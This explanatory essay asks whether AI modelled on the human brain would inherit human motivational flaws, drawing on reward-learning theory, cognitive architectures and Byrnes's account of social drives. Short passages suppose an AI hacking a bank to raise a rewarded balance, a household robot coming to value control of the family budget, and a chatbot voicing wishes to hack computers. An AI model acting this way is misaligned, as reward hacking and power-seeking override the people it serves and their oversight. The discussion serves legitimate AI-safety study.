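# Would an AI modelled on the human mind inherit human motivational flaws?

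## What is copied when an AI imitates the human mind

Engineers can make an artificial intelligence resemble the human mind in several ways. They can simulate the brain's cells, reuse its learning rules, write a list of human needs into a program, or train a network on what people have said and done. Some researchers favour this kind of imitation partly for safety. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that it could yield a familiar kind of intelligence that people have long experience of handling. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that those who want to simulate whole brains similarly hope that an AI whose design mirrors our own might be easier to align with human values.

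But human minds are not especially safe. People wage war, favour their own family and party, and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues themselves ask, "Does drawing inspiration from the human brain risk embedding these flaws into AI systems?" They answer that naively replicating the brain's architecture would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths, and they would rather copy selected traits. Whether anyone can do that depends on what an AI copies from the human mind, and a simulated brain copies something very different from what a chatbot copies.

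The answer also depends on which flaws one has in mind. A motivational failure mode is a regular way in which a mind's motives, rather than a lack of ability, lead it to act badly or believe falsely. An accountant who misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 has made an error of perception, and one who forgets to carry a digit has made an error of calculation. But an accountant who rechecks only the figures that make her department look bad has a motivational flaw. Her eyesight and arithmetic are fine, but her mistakes favour her department, and they would lean the other way if her interests did. Many machine errors are not motivational. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* describes an image classifier that recognised a photograph of a chihuahua but labelled the dog a microwave after someone added a little invisible noise. More ability should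 cure errors of this sort, but it may only make the biased accountant better at justifying hers.

### Where wants come from

A newborn's liking for sweetness is an innate drive, an unlearned source of reward or displeasure that genes set in an animal and a programmer sets in a machine. A learning system also needs a reward function, a rule that rates how good or bad its present situation is. In animals, innate drives largely supply that rule. But the genome does not specify much of what adults want, such as banknotes. These wants are learned desires, which a system acquires because something in its experience came to predict reward.

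The standard account of how this happens is temporal difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, set out the mathematics. For each situation *s*, the learner keeps an estimate V(*s*) of the reward it can expect from there on, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. On moving from *s* to the next situation *s′*, it computes a prediction error:

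δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received in *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. A positive δ means things went better than expected. The learner then adds a fraction α of the error to its old estimate: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

Suppose a teacher gives a small child a gold star and, a moment later, a sweet worth 10 units of reward. The star is worth nothing in itself. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every estimate start at zero. In the first round, the star produces no error, the sweet produces an error of 10, and the sweet's estimated value rises to 5. In the second round, the star leads to a sweet whose estimated value is already 5, so the star's error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and its estimated value rises to 2.25.

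| Round | Error at the star | Value of the star afterwards | Error at the sweet | Value of the sweet afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 9.4 |
| After many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Once the values have settled, an unexpected star produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1, nearly as large as the error from the first sweet. The child now wants stars, and will come to want whatever reliably leads to them, despite having no built-in drive for either. If the sweets stop for good, the same rule brings the star's value back down.

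Brains appear to do something close to this. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount how Schultz, Dayan and Montague recorded from macaque midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. Between 55 and 80 per cent of these neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, kept firing at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later experiments tested whether the signal causes wanting or merely accompanies it. Bech and colleagues describe mice that learned to press a lever because each press switched on their dopamine neurons with light. Some of the mice kept pressing even when each press also brought a shock to the feet.

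The theory has problems. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and dopamine in one region climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which the classical rule does not allow. This matters less here because the rule works in software whatever dopamine does. Dudhabhate and Costa note that programs used it to learn backgammon and chess at master level. A brain and a machine can therefore share the same system of values and errors and still differ completely in the reward, r. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain in much the same way, into parts that learn and parts that hold innate drives.

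### Five degrees of imitation

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study a brain, and Mineault and colleagues use them to sort proposals for AI. The computational level covers the problem the brain is solving, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and internal representations it uses to solve that problem, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Mineault and colleagues place the attempt to work out the brain's reward functions at the computational level.

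Whole brain emulation copies the implementation by simulating one particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation, which must produce a system's outputs by the same internal causes, from looser simulation, which need only match the outputs. An emulation of an ambitious surgeon would be ambitious, even if its makers didn't know where in the brain the ambition lay. This is the only degree of imitation that copies the drives without anyone understanding them. The drives might still not be copied intact. Zanichelli and colleagues report that present models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that includes dopamine, and a copy with that part missing or wrong might have motives that neither the surgeon nor anyone else ever had.

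A brain-like AI uses the brain's algorithms for learning and motivation without copying any particular brain, and its programmers can choose its reward function. For example, a household robot could learn by prediction error, as mammals do, but be rewarded only for a charged battery and clean floors. It would have the machinery through which people come to crave applause, but nothing in its reward function would make applause pleasant.

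The opposite choice is to write the human drives in by hand. That is what psychologists do in some cognitive architectures, a cognitive architecture being the fixed organisation of a mind: its memories, learning rules, sources of motivation and the links between them. One of them is CLARION, which combines explicit symbolic rules with neural networks. According to *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), it has separate subsystems for action, for reasoning and memory, for motivation, and for regulating the rest. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, list its innate drives, which run from food and water to fairness, curiosity, "Recognition and Achievement" and "Dominance and Power". Their sample formulas for two of the social drives multiply a felt deficit by a stimulus that might relieve it, then scale the result and add a baseline:

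- recognition and achievement: 0.40 × deficit × stimulus + 0.10
- affiliation and belongingness: 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20

If each drive has a deficit of 0.8 and a stimulus of 0.5, the wish for recognition has a strength of 0.26 and the wish for company 0.40. CLARION then scores each possible goal by how well it has served each drive in the past, weighted by the drive's current strength, and pursues the goal with the highest total. In Marr's terms, this copies one theory of the computational level. The theory may be wrong about people, but a reader can find the desire for power explicitly named in the program. MIT Media Lab's *MicroPsi* is another architecture built on a motivational system, and its designers want to learn from it how motivation influences both deception and cooperation.

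Engineers could also fine-tune an existing AI, or train it further, on recordings of brain activity or human behaviour. For example, they might adjust a network until its internal response to a picture resembles that of a human visual cortex. Mineault and colleagues list this as a proposal for bringing human and machine representations closer together, so it belongs mainly to the algorithmic level. How much of human motivation the AI would pick up presumably depends on the recordings, since people haggling over money reveal more about rivalry than people looking at photographs of chairs.

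Training on human text copies the mind's output and is not designed to copy any of Marr's levels. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the author's style and stated opinions, but the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. The same should hold for motives. A model trained on a vain person's diary would write vain prose, but its behaviour in situations the diary never covered would be unpredictable.

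### The state of brain emulation and brain-inspired AI

Today's leading AI systems are language models, not copies of brains. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, April 2026) traces several of the field's main ideas to neuroscience, but notes that nearly all current investment goes into transformers, the type of network behind these models, trained on huge fixed datasets. Brain emulation is much further behind. According to the online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece of it mapped down to the synapse is one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC, 2025) announced a simulated mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons. The simulation's wiring cannot be that of any particular mouse, because the largest densely mapped piece of mouse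 brain was also a cubic millimetre.

The most advanced attempts to copy a brain so far are of the fruit fly. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Six months earlier the startup Eon Systems had connected a simulated fly brain to a virtual body. The simulation had more than 125,000 neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the result "still very much a work-in-progress". Mineault (2026), discussing the fly demonstrations that followed the new map in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes that "we have not uploaded flies". A connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but omits, among other things,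 their exact strength and delay.

Convincing behaviour proves little about the mechanism that produces it. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two other colleagues attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. Similarly, an AI that behaves like a jealous or generous person may not contain whatever makes people jealous or generous.

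### Three routes of inheritance

An AI can end up with a human flaw without being an exact copy of a brain. This can happen in three ways: engineers copy the drive behind the flaw, the flaw arises again through learning or competition, or the system absorbs it from human data.

Copied motives don't have to be learned. An emulated person, or a CLARION agent with its drive for dominance switched on, would have them from the start. An AI can also absorb motives from its training data, much as a child picks up the family's contempt for the neighbours along with its accent. In 2023, a chatbot that called itself Sydney told a journalist that it wanted to hack computers and that it loved him. The Transmitter's essay points to the quarrelsome internet text in the chatbot's training data as an explanation.

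The remaining route resembles what can happen to a mild-mannered man who takes a job selling kitchens on commission. He has no taste for exaggeration at first, but exaggeration sells kitchens, so he may well acquire one. If he doesn't, the firm may replace him with somebody who has. Wilson and colleagues allow for something similar in CLARION, whose agents can acquire "derived drives" while satisfying the innate ones. Removing "Dominance and Power" from the list of innate drives would therefore not guarantee an agent that never seeks power. Instrumental convergence is the argument that agents with very different goals would all find survival, resources and power useful. The household robot could come to value control of the family budget because control predicts clean floors, just as the child came to value stars. By the prediction-error rule, this want should fade once control stopped leading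 to clean floors, whereas someone with an innate drive for dominance would go on enjoying control that served no further purpose.

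## How the brain produces social motives

If the human craving for applause is an innate drive, programmers can keep it out of a brain-like AI by not writing it in. If people learn the craving because applause tends to bring them other good things, an AI that learns in the same way might learn it too. Neuroscientists have not settled whether such motives are innate or learned. Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, has made one of the more detailed proposals. He thinks social motives develop from innate drives, and he has tried to work out what circuits could produce them.

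### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part must learn before it is useful. His Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are close to random early in life and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, and one of its functions is to compute the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem. On this view, human and squirrel cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms, but people end up caring about reputations and squirrels about nuts because their steering circuits reward different things.

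Each subsystem has its own access to the senses. A mouse runs from a dark blob expanding overhead, which is usually a bird, and the circuit that detects the blob is in the brainstem. Byrnes argues that it could not be in the visual cortex. The cortex may well learn to represent expanding blobs, but which of its neurons will do so is not determined in advance, so the genes cannot connect those neurons to an escape reflex. Steering circuits are reliable from birth but crude. The human brainstem's face detector, if there is one, seems to respond to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

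Byrnes sorts the innate drives that an AI might have into three categories:

- Drives that intelligence requires. Curiosity is the likeliest example. A pull towards human speech and activity may be another, since a system with undirected curiosity could spend for ever on the shapes of clouds. An AI might need these drives only early in training.
- Human drives that intelligence does not require. Byrnes puts hunger, disgust and fear of spiders here, along with all the social instincts, from sympathy and guilt to jealousy and the wish for status.
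- Drives that programmers invent. An engineer could reward an AI whenever a company's bank balance rises, although no animal has ever had an innate drive of that kind.

Byrnes calls the social instincts optional because people vary so much in them. Sociopaths, autistic people and people with schizophrenia all have unusual social drives, and many are highly intelligent. This is good evidence that a mind can work without the typical social drives, but weaker evidence that it can work without any, because even the high-functioning sociopaths Byrnes describes would rather manipulate people than toys.

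From these categories he concludes that brain-like AI will have non-human motives by default. Engineers must supply the drives that intelligence requires, and they will be tempted to invent others. For example, rewarding a rising bank balance is the obvious way to get an AI that makes money, and it would work until the AI became capable enough to raise the balance by hacking the bank. The optional human drives are much harder to include, because somebody must first find out exactly how they work and developers must then want them. A brain-like AI built along the easiest path would therefore lack both human spite and human kindness. The argument does not apply to whole brain emulation, which copies the steering circuits along with everything else.

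### How genes could reward an idea

A theory of social drives has to explain how innate brain circuits can respond to learned concepts. Byrnes gives an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). An acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics, you gather from it that she thinks you are stupid, and it stings at once. If the sting comes from an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, that circuit must somehow respond to Rita's low opinion of you. But it contains no representation of Rita, politics or opinions. You learned those over your lifetime, and they exist only as unlabelled patterns of activity in your cortex.

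Genes cannot wire the pattern for "Rita thinks I'm stupid" directly to a circuit for displeasure, because they cannot specify which neurons will come to hold that pattern. The brain could learn the connection, but it would need a signal that marks its guesses as right or wrong, and the source of that signal also has to be explained. The same problem arises for "she admires me". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for.

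Fear of spiders is an easier case. A brainstem circuit detects something small and skittering and sets the heart racing. Another circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict when the brainstem is about to react. Every fright corrects its predictions. Before long the word "spider", or the thought of a certain corner of the basement, is enough to set off the predictor, and the brainstem reacts to its output much as it would to a real spider. The genes only had to build a predictor with a fixed output. Experience then connected the concept of a spider to it, so the genes didn't have to locate that concept. Byrnes also calls these circuits Thought Assessors, and according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of them.

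Admiration has no crude outward sign as reliable as skittering. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the brain detects other people's feelings with circuits it has trained on its owner's:

1. Rita comes into view. Brainstem detectors for faces, voices and so on switch on a signal that amounts to "I am thinking of a person". Short-term predictors let the mere thought of Rita switch on the same signal later.
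2. Your attention swings to her, so that the cortex is modelling Rita and not your lunch.
3. For a fraction of a second, you stop attending to your own bodily sensations. Any representation of a feeling that is now active in your cortex is probably about Rita.
4. A predictor that has learned which cortical patterns accompany your own pleasure and displeasure responds to that representation. Its output now tracks how Rita seems to feel.
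5. The predictor stops learning for that moment. Otherwise it would register an error whenever Rita was pleased and you were not, and it would gradually stop responding to her.

Byrnes calls the result a transient empathetic simulation. It need not involve warmth, since gloating over a rival's misery also requires some grasp of that misery. It conveys only feelings. Your hypothalamus has innate uses for pleasure, pain and fear, but if Rita is looking at a saxophone, it can do nothing with that fact.

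### From another person's feeling to a reward

The circuit now needs a rule for turning Rita's apparent feeling into a reward for you. Byrnes gives the rule as a wiring diagram, without numbers. A simplified version is:

reward ≈ F × P × A

F represents whether the brain is treating the other person as a friend or an enemy, here on a scale from +1 (friend) to −1 (enemy). P is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, with displeasure counted as negative. A is arousal, the brief jolt of alertness that marks an encounter as important.

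Suppose you hand a report to your manager, whom you quite like (F = 0.5), and she winces as she reads the first page (P = −6). Dealings with her matter a great deal to you (A = 2), so the reward is 0.5 × −6 × 2 = −6. You like your neighbour just as much, but dealings with him matter less to you (A = 0.5), so if he winces the same way, the reward is only −1.5. If you and your manager have recently fallen out and F has dropped to −0.5, the reward from her wince is +6 and you enjoy it.

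Real brains probably don't multiply so exactly. Byrnes thinks that very high arousal can feel bad by itself, as when someone is overwhelmed. He also leaves open most of what sets F, though he suggests that people drift towards the friendly side when good things tend to happen around them. F may also change quickly. He suggests that someone who calls Genghis Khan a mass murderer and then a gifted leader may flip from one sign to the other mid-sentence.

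In Byrnes's account, a wish for admiration needs no circuit of its own. The formula doesn't include what the other person is thinking about, so by itself it seems to explain why you want your manager to be happy but not why you want her to be happy with you. But Byrnes argues that the circuit fires most strongly when she makes eye contact, turns to face you or says your name, and at those moments she is nearly always thinking about you. By the prediction-error rule, a learned desire attaches to whatever regularly precedes reward, which in this case is her being pleased with you.

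In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see a friend | Sympathy Reward: the friend's pleasure feels good and the friend's suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when the friend thinks well of you |
| You see an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: the enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with the enemy |

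Byrnes attributes much of human status-seeking and norm-following to Approval Reward. The two hostile rewards come from the same parts as the two friendly ones, with a sign reversed, which matters for whether engineers could copy only the friendly pair. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how an AI might use something like these instincts. He also expects human social life to involve separate circuits for play, loneliness, love and the wish to be feared.

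A person's compassion and wish for admiration often differ in strength, even if one circuit produces both. Byrnes suggests that experience causes the difference. For example, a woman who hardly notices a voice across the room, but always reacts when somebody looks her in the eye, will get the circuit's rewards mostly when other people are thinking about her, so she will come to care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Byrnes guesses that thrill-seekers, who have low arousal, tend to be like this, but says he has not checked. If experience does have this effect, two AIs with identical copies of the circuit could turn out quite differently, one kind and the other vain, depending on whom they met in training and how.

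Envy is missing from the table. Byrnes once treated it as a social instinct but now suspects that it is ordinary frustrated craving. Seeing another child with a juice box can remind a child of juice she can't have, and so can seeing an empty shelf in a shop. If he is right, an AI with no social drives might still be envious, because whatever makes frustrated craving unpleasant could produce envy.

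### Evidence from animals

Parts of this picture have solid experimental support. The match between dopamine signals and prediction errors, despite complications, supports the idea that brains learn from reward. There is also good evidence that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus can control a whole drive. One such group responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. The Asterisk essay describes comparable findings for social behaviour in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant and increase contact after a reunion, and David Anderson's at Caltech found a different set that helps to control mating. Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem,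 as one would expect if evolution had built many specialised circuits there and left the cortex fairly uniform.

Songbirds show that a brain can base rewards on something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. During practice, its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the memory, but these error signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. An innate system can therefore reward an animal for matching a standard that its genes could not have specified, which is roughly what a drive for admiration would have to do.

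None of this tests the social circuit itself. In experiments, rats free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it. That fits the formula, but Byrnes points out that the rats might find a happy squeak rewarding without simulating anyone's feelings. He does not know where the friend-or-enemy neurons are, but guesses that they are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus, in two groups that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. The location of the signal for thinking of a person is also unknown. He is confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the empathetic simulation, and much less confident about the particular social drives. The Asterisk essay, although sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

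Byrnes's theory may be hard to validate. One reader of *Social drives 1* complained that Byrnes seemed to add parts to the model as objections came up, and the reader proposed some experiments. In one, researchers would record activity in the brow and cheek muscles while people switched between admiring and condemning the same person. If F can have only one sign at a time, the two expressions should alternate rather than blend. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result, because nobody knows how facial expressions map onto the circuit. This is a serious weakness, because if the theory can explain either result, the many everyday experiences it fits do not count for much in its favour. Researchers could test it better by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outputs, and examining each target in turn.

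### Rival accounts of where social motives come from

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AI safety* (2022), Byrnes places his view between two older ones. One of them, evolved modularity, whose best-known advocates include Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, holds that the mind is a collection of inborn specialized systems for language, intuitive physics, social relations and so on. If that were true, an AI with only the brain's general learning rules would be socially inept as well as indifferent, and engineers would have to copy each system separately. Language models learn grammar and a good deal of social understanding through one general training method, which makes it hard to believe that machines need these separate systems, though it doesn't show how people learn the same things. Byrnes accepts modularity for the hypothalamus and brainstem but rejects it for the cortex.

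The opposite extreme is the view that the brain is a universal learning machine, which uses one powerful algorithm to learn language, physics and social life. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur turned neuroscientist, takes a similar view in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He regards the neocortex as a model of the world with no goals of its own, and attributes the troublesome urges to older parts of the brain. He concludes that a machine that copied only the neocortex would not inherit those urges.

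Byrnes agrees that copying the cortex would not copy human drives, but he thinks the argument is incomplete. A cortex without a reward function has no goals, and companies want machines that pursue goals. They will therefore add some source of motivation, and the danger depends on which one. Byrnes also finds Hawkins inconsistent. Hawkins hopes that our intelligent neocortex will free us from our primitive drives, but a neocortex with no goals could not aspire to freedom or to anything else. Byrnes thinks even the wish to understand the universe originates in the Steering Subsystem.

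A more hopeful possibility is that empathy is a by-product of how the brain learns to predict reward. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) starts from the fact that no animal can experience every situation, so its brain must learn to estimate how rewarding an unfamiliar one would be. It does this by judging how closely the situation resembles familiar ones. An efficient brain will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" with many of the same neurons, because learning every concept twice would be wasteful. The learned estimate for one's own pain therefore partly applies to hers, and her pain registers as bad. On this account, empathy did not have to evolve separately, though evolution may have strengthened it for offspring and weakened it for rivals.

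Millidge predicts that empathy is widespread among mammals and strongest towards similar creatures. He cites rats that refuse to press a lever for food when pressing it also shocks another rat. He also reports that psychopaths tend to learn poorly from punishment, which would fit if their lack of empathy is one symptom of a general fault in learning about reward. An AI with a learned reward model might then come to care about people without anyone designing it to. How much it cared would depend on how similar its representations of human experiences were to its representations of its own. Millidge concedes that a program spread across a data centre may have little in common with a being that has a body.

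Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu with feta. They look alike, but people who dislike tofu don't keep disliking feta for that reason once they have tasted it. Brains are good at learning that similar things have different consequences, and eating tofu has different consequences for you than watching someone else eat it. The rule from the previous section shows how fast the spillover should vanish. Say a baby who loves hugs sees her brother hugged and expects a reward of 4. She gets nothing, so the error is −4, and with a learning rate of 0.5 her estimate falls to 2. It falls to 1 and then 0.5 the next two times she sees him hugged. Adults still wince at other people's injuries, so something must protect the response from correction.

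In the comments on his essay, Millidge accepted some of this. He said that people lose a good deal of empathy with experience, and that where it lasts, the brain probably has a mechanism that turns the spillover into real reward, perhaps after checking whether the other person is a friend. This mechanism is close to Byrnes's circuit. The two still disagree about how much empathy arises without a dedicated mechanism, but neither now gives much reason to expect lasting kindness from an AI that keeps learning from its own rewards, unless engineers build in something to preserve it.

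Jacob Cannell, a programmer and entrepreneur, makes the claim that matters most for human flaws. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he traces the desires for power, status, knowledge and even fun to a single quantity called empowerment, which roughly means having many options. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues gave it a mathematical definition in 2005, and later researchers often use this version:

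empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's next sequence of actions, and S′ is the resulting state of the world. I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Someone who can bring about 8 outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits. If an influential friend raises the number of outcomes to 32, empowerment rises to 5 bits.

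Programs that maximise approximations of this quantity learn to use keys, escape predators and move to the middle of mazes, with no other reward. People exert much of their influence over the future through other people, so Cannell regards status as one more way of keeping options open. In replies that Byrnes printed in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Cannell describes how a child might come to want status. An infant tries to control whatever strongly affects its surroundings, which at first includes its own limbs and soon includes its parents' beliefs. The same learning signal drives both efforts, and no gene for status is necessary.

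Cannell makes exceptions for sex and altruism, which he thinks depend on innate mechanisms. If he is right, the designers of a brain-like AI would have to build in concern for others. An appetite for status and power would arise without anyone copying it, because curiosity and a taste for control are useful to almost any learner.

Byrnes objects that a baby cannot work out which actions will keep its options open in twenty years, so evolution had to supply simpler drives that roughly add up to empowerment, including one for status. He notes that children crave respect very young, often when it gets them nothing, and that he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him far more. People also differ enormously in how much they want admiration, as they do in sensitivity to pain, whereas nearly everyone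 learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. Cannell could answer that fame and influence usually go together, and that people might keep courting the famous out of habit in the few cases where it doesn't benefit them. These observations are casual and can't replace finding the brain circuit responsible, but they suggest that something in people makes admiration pleasant for its own sake.

Even if Byrnes is right about people, an AI could come to want a good reputation because it is useful, just as the household robot might come to want the family budget. Without Approval Reward, though, the AI probably would not want admiration from anyone who could not help it.

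## Status seeking

Psychologists use "status" to mean the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, distinguish it from power, which is control over things that others need, and from being liked. A manager who got his job through an uncle may have power over a department that doesn't respect him, and a much-loved cousin may be someone the family rarely asks for advice. People give status to those who seem able and willing to help them, so a confident but incompetent person can have a lot of it.

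The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White try to explain in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) why people defer voluntarily. In their account, people who could identify and copy the most successful person around did better than people who learned from just anyone. Copying a skilled boat-builder takes long hours at his side, so learners evolved a readiness to flatter such people in exchange for that time. Newcomers could then save effort by copying whoever already had many admirers. Henrich and Gil-White call this freely given rank prestige, as distinct from dominance, which rests on force or threats. The writer Kevin Simler adds in his Melting Asphalt essay *Social Status* that people avoid the dominant but seek out the prestigious.

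### Do people want status for itself?

Anderson and colleagues consider a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it does not merely serve another motive, and it appears across cultures, ages and personalities.

The desire for status does well on the first two. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose status was one standard deviation higher reported well-being about 0.45 standard deviations higher. When business students graduated and took jobs, they became happier if their status among colleagues was higher than it had been among classmates, and less happy if it was lower. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term feelings better than the satisfaction of other needs did, although the questions also covered feeling proud of something, which is slightly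 different. Threats to status have strong effects too. Across 208 stress studies, the hormone cortisol rose more than three times as much when other people might judge the participants as when nobody would. In Detroit, the most common trigger of homicidal conflicts between men was a threat to somebody's status, often in a quarrel over something trivial, such as whose turn it was at the pool table.

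The third test, whether people want status for itself, is harder. Anderson and colleagues mainly ask whether people seek status in order to be liked, and it seems they don't. People boast, which makes them look more competent but less likeable, and they avoid asking for help even though asking can win affection. But status also brings influence, privileges and scarce goods, and the review does not rule out that people want it for those. Anderson and colleagues even expect that modern social life would produce a strong desire for status if people had not evolved one. The best evidence that people want status for itself is an experiment in which participants in five countries gave up money to win applause, which had very little practical benefit. How much they would sacrifice varied by country, and other cross-cultural evidence is limited.

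Having status does not seem to make people want it less. Students with high standing in their dormitory had larger cortisol responses than others when they had to perform in front of an audience. In a separate experiment, participants who learned that their group thought highly of them gave more to the group's common fund in the next round, while those told they had middling status gave less. A designer might welcome status seeking in an AI if it led the AI to contribute more to a group in this way.

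### What brain scans add

Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato compared praise with money in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008). They scanned the brains of 19 people during two tasks. In one, participants picked one of three cards for a chance to win cash. In the other, they saw appraisals of their character, which they believed came from people who had seen their answers to a personality questionnaire. Both good appraisals and cash activated the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. NIPS (2008), the institute where the three worked, concluded that the striatum processes social and monetary rewards alike.

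There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. According to Scientific American's *For the Brain, Cash Is Good, Status Is Better*, the striatum also responded to bad appraisals and losses, and was quiet only for neutral results. Some of its activity may therefore mark an event as important rather than pleasant. Activity in the same region may also come from different cells. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that in macaques, the striatal neurons that responded to another monkey's rank overlapped little with those that responded to a drink.

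Later experiments with similar tasks only partly agree. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* reports that social and monetary incentives activated overlapping regions, including the lower part of the striatum. *Your smile won’t affect me* found activity in the lower striatum when people expected to see a smiling face but none when they expected money, and the social response covered only five voxels, the tiny cubes that make up a brain scan. In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, the upper striatum responded while people waited for either kind of reward, but receiving the reward mainly activated areas at the back of the brain. These studies used different tasks and participants, so they are not strict replications, but they weaken the case for one shared reward centre.

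The source of the praise also matters. In *Wanting to like* (Hughes, Leong and colleagues, 2018), 22 young men rated the attractiveness of women in photographs, then saw what they believed were the women's ratings of them, which a computer had chosen at random. Striatal activity rose with the woman's rating, but only if the man had rated her highly. When a woman he had rated low gave him a good rating, he tended to like her even less afterwards. This fits Byrnes's formula, in which another person's pleasure is rewarding only if you regard that person as a friend. It also fits the view that approval is worth having when it might lead to something else, and the paper suggests that people value approval insofar as it brings them closer to people they like.

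*Neural mechanisms of social dominance* describes a 2008 experiment by Caroline Zink and colleagues in which participants competed on reaction speed against players shown with their pictures and ranks. Hughes and colleagues list this experiment among the studies that found reward signals when people received good news about themselves. The amygdala seems to keep track of people's rank. Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012), in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, found that its activity followed people's growing knowledge of a social hierarchy but not of a non-social one. But a person can track rank closely without enjoying it, as a nervous junior officer does.

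Even if praise and money produced identical brain activity, this would not show that the pleasure of praise is innate, because money is itself a learned reward. Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experiments on people and animals in *Defining Social Reward*, and report that researchers still disagree about whether social rewards are pleasant from birth or become so because other people supply food and shelter. Brain scans of adults cannot easily settle this, because the activity would look the same by adulthood in either case.

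### Prestige as a hidden goal

Byrnes associates a bolder theory with several writers, including Simler and the economist Robin Hanson. In its strongest form, the theory holds that people generally act to maximise their future prestige, even when they sincerely believe they are doing something else. For example, a donor might think she is giving to a hospital because she cares about the sick, when the plaque with her name on it motivates her more than she would admit. People have good reason to hide such a motive. *Be careful what you wish for* reports that people give less status to those who seem to want it. In one of its experiments, participants read about the same hard-working person, but found the work less admirable when it was explained by a wish for status than by a wish to achieve something.

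Byrnes doubts that prestige is a basic goal. Status is too abstract for genes to locate in the cortex, so a drive like CLARION's "Recognition and Achievement" could not be built into the brain. He thinks the genes supply only Approval Reward, and that several familiar motives grow out of it. Your sister is immediately pleased with you if you mend her bicycle but not if you break it, so you learn to seek credit and avoid blame. This can become a real wish to help, but it can also lead people to sugar-coat reports or pretend not to have noticed a problem. Some people are glad to see you whatever you have just done, and because their gladness is rewarding too, you come to want the general admiration we call status.

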